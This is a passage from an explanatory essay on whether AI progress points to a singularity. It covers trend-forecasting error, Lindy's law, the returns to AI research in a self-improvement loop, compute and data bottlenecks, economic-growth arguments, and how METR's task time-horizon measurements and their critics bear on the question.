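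Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

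τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. If the estimated trend is slightly too steep, the forecast gets further from the truth each year.

With m = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at 20 years. With m = 33, the ratios are only about 3.6 and 5.6. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast covers more years than the data do, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend itself.

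Their tests covered 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. After they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew about as the formula predicts. Some trends broke, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though the evidence for this was limited.

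Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 to $0.82 per watt in 2013. They gave only a 5% chance that panels would cost at least that much in 2030. Continuing the trend gives about 25 cents per watt for 2025. The actual price on the world market was roughly 10 cents, below the central forecast but within its range.

This record is encouraging for anyone who extends a trend by ten years, but it probably makes progress look more dependable than it was. The researchers started with 66 technologies and kept 53, leaving out those whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, such as nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out.

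The tests also covered steady exponential trends over 20 years at most. They don't directly support extending a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, let alone extending it to infinity.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

When forecasters know too little about a trend to model it, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

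The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, with more time ahead than behind. More generally, if a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within another x years is

x/(a + x)

When x equals a, this is one half, so the median time remaining equals the trend's current age. The average is infinite, because a few trends would last enormously long.

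Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI. If the current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years. Alexander doesn't prefer this to a proper model, but he argues that people who are sure progress will stop before some alarming level should explain either what will stop it or why they reject the default.

The demand is fair, but it also applies to optimists about a trend. Under the rule, a trend has only an even chance of reaching twice its present age, and a change of shape could mean faster growth as well as slower.

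One objection is that the forecaster chooses the start date. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, and with that date the chance that the trend will end within two years falls to 18%. Starting from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 gives 12.5%, and starting from the spread of chatbots in 2023 gives 40%.

World population shows the same problem with a known outcome. Its growth rate peaked in 1963. In 1960, the rule would have given a 1% chance of the acceleration ending within three years if it began in 1700, but 17% if it began in 1945, and either starting date would have been defensible.

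The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to write about a trend when it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. Many processes also have a typical life span, which is why nobody expects a 90-year-old to live another 90 years.

The rule also doesn't account for known limits. Applied in 1960 to a population trend that began in 1700, it gives about an 80% chance that population would stay on its hyperbola until late 2026, when the number of people would have been infinite. In 2001, when clock speeds had been rising for 30 years, the rule would have given only a 9% chance that they would stop rising within three years, and Gelsinger's calculation of heat was a much better guide.

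### A chain of S-curves

When one technology replaces another, as jet engines replaced propellers, the envelope curve over their S-curves can look like a single exponential. This happens only if each new technology has a higher ceiling and arrives at the right time.

Suppose four technologies have ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and reach their inflection points in years 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each initially grows at a continuous rate of about 25% a year. The table compares their total output with an exponential that grows tenfold every 20 years.

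| Year | Technology growing fastest in absolute terms | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | First | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 30 | Second | 17 | 21 |
| 40 | Second | 67 | 67 |
| 50 | Third | 184 | 212 |
| 60 | Third | 676 | 670 |
| 70 | Fourth | 1,793 | 2,119 |
| 80 | Fourth | 6,103 | 6,700 |
| 90 | Fourth | 10,350 | 21,187 |
| 100 | Fourth | 11,043 | 67,000 |

For 60 years, the total stays within 20% of the exponential, even though the first three technologies level off in that time. Someone who looked only at the first technology in year 30 would have predicted a plateau at 10 and been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Extrapolating the total from year 80 would have given a forecast for year 100 that was off by a factor of six, because no fifth technology arrived.

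The small waves in the total are no warning of this. Growth slows a little each time a new technology takes over from the old one, and in year 80 it is still within its usual range. Modis calculated that the transition is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90% complete. At that stage, the old technology still makes up most of the total unless the new one has a far higher ceiling.

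The separate curves contain more information than the total. If a fifth technology with a ceiling of 100,000 were on schedule, it would already provide about a tenth of total output in year 80. A forecaster who looked for it and found nothing would have good reason to expect a slowdown that the total didn't yet show.

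## What would continued acceleration require, and what would a limit look like?

To check whether the next technology is coming, forecasters have to look at what causes progress instead of extending the curve. For AI, the most important cause is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that makes AI better. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows and how fast improvements become harder to find.

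### When does the loop accelerate?

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, those computers could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

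A larger workforce finds improvements sooner, but each one makes the next harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, show which effect is stronger. This is the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

With r at 1.2, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for capability to double, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so the research takes only 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before, and the doubled workforce needs 1.19 times as long.

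If the first doubling takes a year, the loop reaches these gains after the following times:

| Gain in capability | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 6.3 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 8.3 years | 20 years | 164 years |
| Infinite | 9.2 years | Never | Never |

When r is about 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, with a scale effect B of 1 − 1/r, or about 0.17. When r is 0.8, capability never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

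For a large speed-up, r must also stay above 1 for a long time. If r is 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after capability has grown a million-fold. If r dropped below 1 after a hundredfold gain in capability, the pace of progress would have roughly doubled and would then slow down.

Chan and colleagues give a faster example, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that economists usually assume it at most doubles the speed, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If it exactly doubles the speed and r is still about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. If r is 1.2 instead, it takes about three.

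### How large is r?

The estimates most often used in this debate come from Ho and Whitfill, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. For computer chess, where the data are better, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to rule out acceleration.

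These numbers depend on rough proxies. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in an area. Computing power also grew very quickly over the period they studied, and some software improvements work well only on large computers. If growing computing power made part of the software progress possible, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

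Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. They also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, and it is unclear how to convert this into a number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model treats the number of researchers as a substitute for their talent. This assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If they couldn't, smarter AI would add more to research than the standard model predicts, and running more copies would add less.

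Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be today, while people still do much of the work. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

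Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is an overestimate. It is below the 15% threshold, but that threshold assumes that software efficiency triples every year. The same researchers also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The available data therefore can't establish that the loop is still too weak.

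### Do ideas become too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. His example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is new medicines. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by putting about 18 times as much effort into research. Ideas became harder to find, but the figures still imply a very high r of roughly 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled only about four times. The effort included equipment as well as people,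 which makes r higher than it would be for labour alone. The same economists' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of only about 0.3.

Despite this high r, chip progress stayed roughly exponential because people still did most of the research, and better chips didn't automatically produce more researchers. An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if the product also supplies the labour that improves it.

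Thorstad argues that even slightly diminishing returns would add up over many rounds and greatly slow the growth of intelligence. But the workforce grows over the same rounds. If r is 1.2, then after ten doublings the next one takes about 320 times as much research as the first, while the workforce is about 1,000 times as large. His argument works if r is below 1 or falls below it, so it needs evidence about r as well as evidence that research gets harder.

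The AI researcher François Chollet had made a stronger claim in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). In his simulation, researchers take turns choosing from a fixed set of possible discoveries, each trying to get the most impact from limited effort. The first achieves 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that a self-improving AI would slow almost to a stop, although it might accelerate at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. The long-run result follows from his assumption that the discoveries are finite, and he acknowledged that he had no data on how many there are.

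### Tasks that resist automation

Research could also slow down because AI can do only part of it. A job takes at least as long as the part that can't be sped up, which is why adding processor cores to a computer brings limited gains. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this principle to economic growth. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links", because human work that improves slowly continues to limit output even when machines do most of the other tasks.

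If AI improves some parts of AI training much more than others, the result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training an AI system consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Progress speeds up while AI improves that process, then slows because the other process now uses nearly all the computing power.

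The maximum speed-up rises as AI learns to do more tasks. It is tenfold when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold at 99%. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which software and hardware research could accelerate explosively despite bottlenecks if automation advanced quickly enough. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

A permanent weak link would rule out infinite growth, but it might still allow an intelligence explosion if the term includes a large, finite speedup. If research became ten times as fast and stayed that way, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

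### Computing power, experiments and data

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million new AI researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

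Tom Davidson gives a formula for this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With equal weight on both inputs, it is

speed of progress = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The constant ρ is negative if the two inputs can't easily replace each other. With ρ at −0.2, a thousand times as much labour makes progress only about ten times as fast, and even infinite labour makes it only 32 times as fast. With ρ at −1, the maximum is just twice today's speed.

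In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that if labour can easily replace computing power, the feedback loop can explode, again only if r exceeds 1. If it can't, software research can explode only if each improvement makes further improvements so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own. That is very unlikely, since human research usually gets harder.

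Their attempt to measure which case applies to AI companies gave no clear answer. Companies already use small experiments to predict how well large models will work, and better predictions would let researchers do more with the same computers. But if small experiments don't reveal which ideas matter at the largest scale, computing power will remain a bottleneck.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

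Computing power for training the largest models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. It can't keep growing so much faster than the economy indefinitely, because companies would eventually be unable to earn or borrow enough to pay for it. Electricity shortages and local opposition could slow it sooner. In the first three months of 2026, opponents stopped at least 20 American data centre projects. But better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers. This second feedback loop is slower, since factories and power plants take years to build.

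Data could also run short. According to a forecast cited by Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may require waiting for cells to grow. AI research is closer to programming, because a computer can quickly test many changes to an AI system. A shortage of data may therefore slow AI's progress in other fields more than it slows the loop.

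### How fast and how far could it go?

Even with enough computers and data, training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that a whole round of improvement could take almost no time. Changing the software around a model takes seconds, but probably brings only limited gains on its own. New training methods take months, and new chip-making machines can take decades.

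Ord therefore expects growth to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and growth slows, giving the curve an S shape. Acceleration would then end well before growth did, and someone who saw the growth rate stop rising could easily think AI was near its ceiling.

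Progress could reach a limit at very different levels. Neural networks might turn out to be a poor route to high intelligence, or silicon chips might reach their limits even though other kinds of computer could do far better. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. An AI that used all the energy of the Sun would have to spread to other stars to grow further, and the number of stars within reach increases at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

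Thorstad suspects that some limits are close, because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. The progress of language models is evidence against this. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. The field was clearly not near its limit in 2019, though this doesn't show how much more improvement is possible.

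### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad mainly argues that the claim that a singularity will happen needs unusually strong evidence, because it would require very fast growth to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. He also doubts the claim because new ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits can slow growth, and intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

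He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips had grown 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

This argument depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. The feedback loop depends on how much more useful a program would be as a researcher, which neither scale measures.

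Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the evidence others have offered for explosive growth. Chalmers supported his claim about proportionate gains by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. That is one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

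The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI could improve rapidly in several ways, for example by reading the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this might help, but an AI would gain little from reading the same library again. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis need improvements that can continue over many rounds.

Estimates of r give the advocates better evidence than Chalmers had, but these also come from a limited period. Thorstad shows that nobody has established that r would stay above 1 long enough for a singularity, but he doesn't show that it wouldn't. His conclusion that a singularity deserves very little credence therefore depends mostly on how unlikely one thought it was to begin with.

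### From better AI to explosive economic growth

A fast loop inside AI companies wouldn't necessarily cause explosive growth in the whole economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Roodman's curve reaches that rate by about 2043. But income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

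Davidson explains how AI could change this. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would largely disappear. More machines would produce more output, which could be invested in still more machines and research.

The economists Davidson cites were much less optimistic. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every respondent was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents saw only 20th-century growth rates and answered no questions about AI or explosive growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible as populations level off.

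In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the objections to explosive growth and thought diminishing returns to research were unlikely to be decisive. Even if new ideas added little, the falling cost of computing could make machine workers cheap, and the economy could grow very quickly by building more of them. This argument works only if machines can do nearly all kinds of work. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks would again hold back growth.

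### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a change had begun in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final version 2021), and concluded that a singularity wasn't near. The central question is whether information can replace other things. People need food, and factories need energy and materials however good their software is. Growth can speed up without limit if information is a good substitute for these things, but otherwise further progress in computing eventually makes little difference.

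Nordhaus first tested this for consumers, using 89 categories of American spending since 1929. Categories with rising prices tended to take a larger share of spending. If cheap goods easily replaced others, categories with falling prices would have gained share instead. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on things like housing and health care, where productivity grows slowly.

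For production, he built a model in which information technology improves at a constant rate and can replace labour fairly easily. Growth in the model still accelerates, because capital gradually takes over the economy. The model gives six predictions, which a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises:

| If a singularity were near | What Nordhaus found in US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing |
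| Owners of capital would receive a share of income approaching 100% | Their share was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods would become very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling only slowly |
| The capital stock would grow faster than output | It was falling slightly relative to output |
| Information technology would make up more and more of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but slowly |
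| Wage growth would speed up, because each worker would have more capital | It was slowing |

Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as failures. The two rising shares fit the model, but at their recent pace neither would come close to dominating the economy this century. Other causes, such as less competition between companies, could also raise capital's share of income.

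The data end before the spread of AI chatbots. A more recent survey of more than 5,000 business executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that the first test would have given much the same result in the early 2020s. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

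The tests are good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun, but weaker evidence of how soon one could begin. In Nordhaus's model, capital takes over the economy gradually, so the warning signs appear long before growth explodes. But if a feedback loop started in a few AI companies, it could progress far before it showed up in national data on wages or productivity.

### Signs of a limit, and what can mimic them

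A falling growth rate can reveal a limit while the quantity itself is still rising, as it did for world population in the 1960s. But a test that has become too easy can produce the same pattern. In August 2026, the longest tasks that the research organisation METR used to measure AI time horizons took people about 16 hours. Results on those tasks would level off even if models could do work that takes people months. Growth can also slow because of a chip shortage or a government ban, or because an old technology has little room left to improve and its replacement still contributes little. A slowdown is better evidence of a limit if it appears in several different measures while research input is still growing as fast as before.

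A rising cost per unit of progress could also be a sign of a limit, but it can occur while progress continues. Ideas usually get harder to find, and chip research kept up the same pace even as it came to need 18 times as much effort. It is more useful to check whether r is falling. If research spending quadrupled and capability only doubled, r would appear to be 0.5. But if chip prices and researchers' salaries had also doubled, the real amount of research would only have doubled, and r would be 1. Companies may also spend heavily on tools that take time to make research more productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and nobody would expect research to become 100 times as productive in the same period.

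The choice of scale can also create this sign. If a score is logarithmic, like an Elo rating, each extra point represents the same percentage improvement. Exponentially growing input then adds points only at a steady rate, even when no limit is near. Before treating rising inputs as a warning, it helps to check whether the measure of progress would show exponential improvement as a straight line.

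If AI keeps improving at only a few kinds of task, that could mean its methods don't work elsewhere. At present, progress is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate in these areas but stay slow in work that is harder to judge, such as choosing research questions. But uneven progress could also be an early stage of broader progress. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might find a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with almost every task.

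Slow adoption can also make progress look narrow, since a hospital or court may take years to use a system that already works. It therefore helps to test the lagging abilities directly instead of waiting for them to affect the economy. If they are improving steadily, AI may be reaching different tasks at different times. A limit is more likely if they stop improving for several years even though companies are spending heavily on them and the tests still have room for higher scores.

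## Do today's AI trends point to a singularity?

The best-known measure of AI progress, METR's estimate of how long a task AI models can complete, shows no sign of levelling off. It doubled about every seven months until early 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Doubling times would shrink if progress were heading for a singularity, but they would also shrink if growth had sped up just once, from one exponential rate to another.

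As with any trend, three claims need separate evidence: that the data fit an accelerating curve, that the curve will continue, and that it leads to the expected event. Most of the recent findings about AI bear on only one of these claims.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ordinary test scores can't show whether growth is exponential because they stop at 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit.

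METR pays people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and it averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt each task about six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

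Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. The chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who did them were also new to the work, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

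| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Latest estimate | About 3.6 months |

METR (2026) added more long tasks in its January update, and this alone shortened the estimated doubling times. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. But growth was faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain all of the speedup.

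*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 3.6-month doubling time and finds that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only seven or eight hours by November 2026.

Growth has therefore sped up, but the doubling time hasn't fallen steadily. The January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was already shorter than the November one. The two estimates used different tasks, so this doesn't prove that growth slowed in 2026. But a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 explains the figures at least as well as a growth rate that keeps rising. In its first paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, although most of the fast growth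 came later.

### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future.

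The best models around June 2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours. Since the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, the ceiling would be roughly 3 to 4 hours.

The two groups measured error differently. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and his co-authors fitted theirs to the time itself. If a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5 minutes, and 190 minutes for one whose horizon is 173, the first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by about 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the first squared error is therefore about 55 times as large as the second. In raw minutes, the second squared error is almost 12 times as large as the first.

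A fit to raw times therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or so of data. In that period, horizons rose by a fairly similar number of minutes each month, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. The fit also gives the most weight to the least certain estimates. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.1 Codex Max was 173 minutes, with a range from 81 to 411.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison isn't fair, because METR didn't choose its curve to minimise errors in raw time. A 5-minute error is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so the sigmoid's closer fit is weak evidence that it is the right curve.

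They also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without step-by-step reasoning. "Reasoning" is the ability it gains from training to work through a problem before answering, a kind of training that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each component follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The components multiply because reasoning greatly improves a good base model but is of little use without one.

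In the fitted model, the inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning was still to come, on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

The paper proves a general result about such products. When three sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied, all three grow exponentially at first, and the product's percentage growth rate is the sum of theirs. That rate falls to about two-thirds of its initial value when the first sigmoid levels off, to about one-third when the second does, and to zero when the third does. As in a chain of S-curves, progress ends if no new component arrives. Growth only slows down in this simple version, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning starts to contribute only in late 2024.

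Ge and his co-authors wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They didn't claim to have a reliable forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. Their two-part model also has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and nobody has confirmed that the components multiply.

Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the paper didn't include it. This estimate alone couldn't refute the sigmoid, because its range was from less than 2 hours to 21 hours. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. The range was 5 to 66 hours, so even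 the lowest value was above the sigmoid's ceiling. The new tasks had raised some estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%, but that is far too little to explain the difference.

The two-part model also failed, though later. Its curve should have flattened below the seven-month exponential in July 2026, but by November the longest horizon was more than three times what that exponential predicts.

Ge and his co-authors expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. But they didn't define a breakthrough, so a supporter could attribute any further growth to one. The failure of their curves is good evidence that AI progress didn't start to level off in 2025 or early 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether the trend will continue, because early data show little about where a ceiling is.

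### The curve behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. One of the forecasts behind these dates extended METR's trend, with considerable weight on a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the next doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, the time horizon becomes infinite after D/s months. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a next doubling that takes 3.6 months.

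| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 months | Never |
| 5% | 20 months | 6 years |
| 10% | 17 months | 3 years |
| 15% | 15 months | 2 years |

The three forecasts for when AI reaches a time horizon of one working year differ by only seven months, but they put an infinite horizon two years away, six years away or never. METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2023 have ranged from 2.9 to 5.4 months, depending on the tasks and the starting year, so we can't tell from the data whether the reduction in doubling time is 5%, 10% or zero.

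The formula D/s also doesn't include the current time horizon. A horizon of 27 seconds would reach infinity on the same day as one of 27 hours, provided the next doubling took equally long. The blogger titotal made a similar criticism of the forecast in 2025, arguing that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the date.

The scenario uses this shape for two reasons. Someone who can complete a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires many. Also, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

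These are reasonable arguments for expecting doubling times to shrink at some point, although they don't establish by how much. But they also imply that the infinity would only mean AI had caught up with people on long tasks, which requires a finite level of ability. Similarly, the running time between failures of Ord's machine becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes. The curve could therefore reach its singularity without an explosive change in technology, and whether such a change followed would depend on what AI did next.

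### What the measurements leave uncertain

The longest horizons are the least certain because there are few long tasks. After the January update, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Even with the added tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ranged from about 3 to 12 hours.

Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with adjustments for people who failed and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between people's times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

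If every horizon changes by the same factor, the whole curve moves up or down without getting steeper. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 changes the date AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. An error that grew with task length would matter more. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, its times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be improving faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

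Another problem is that tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Below and above that range, difficulty rose about as METR assumes.

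A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend probably overstated their progress in those years. The later growth is more impressive, because horizons have kept doubling at least as fast since the tasks started getting harder again. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

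Other critics doubt that the tasks measure anything important. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, many of them from its own circles. METR acknowledges much of the first point. A computer can score all its tasks, and few of them penalize mistakes or involve working with others. Unrealistic tasks weaken the claim about what the trend leads to more than the claim that there is a trend, because AI can improve on the same tasks even if they are a poor sample of people's jobs.

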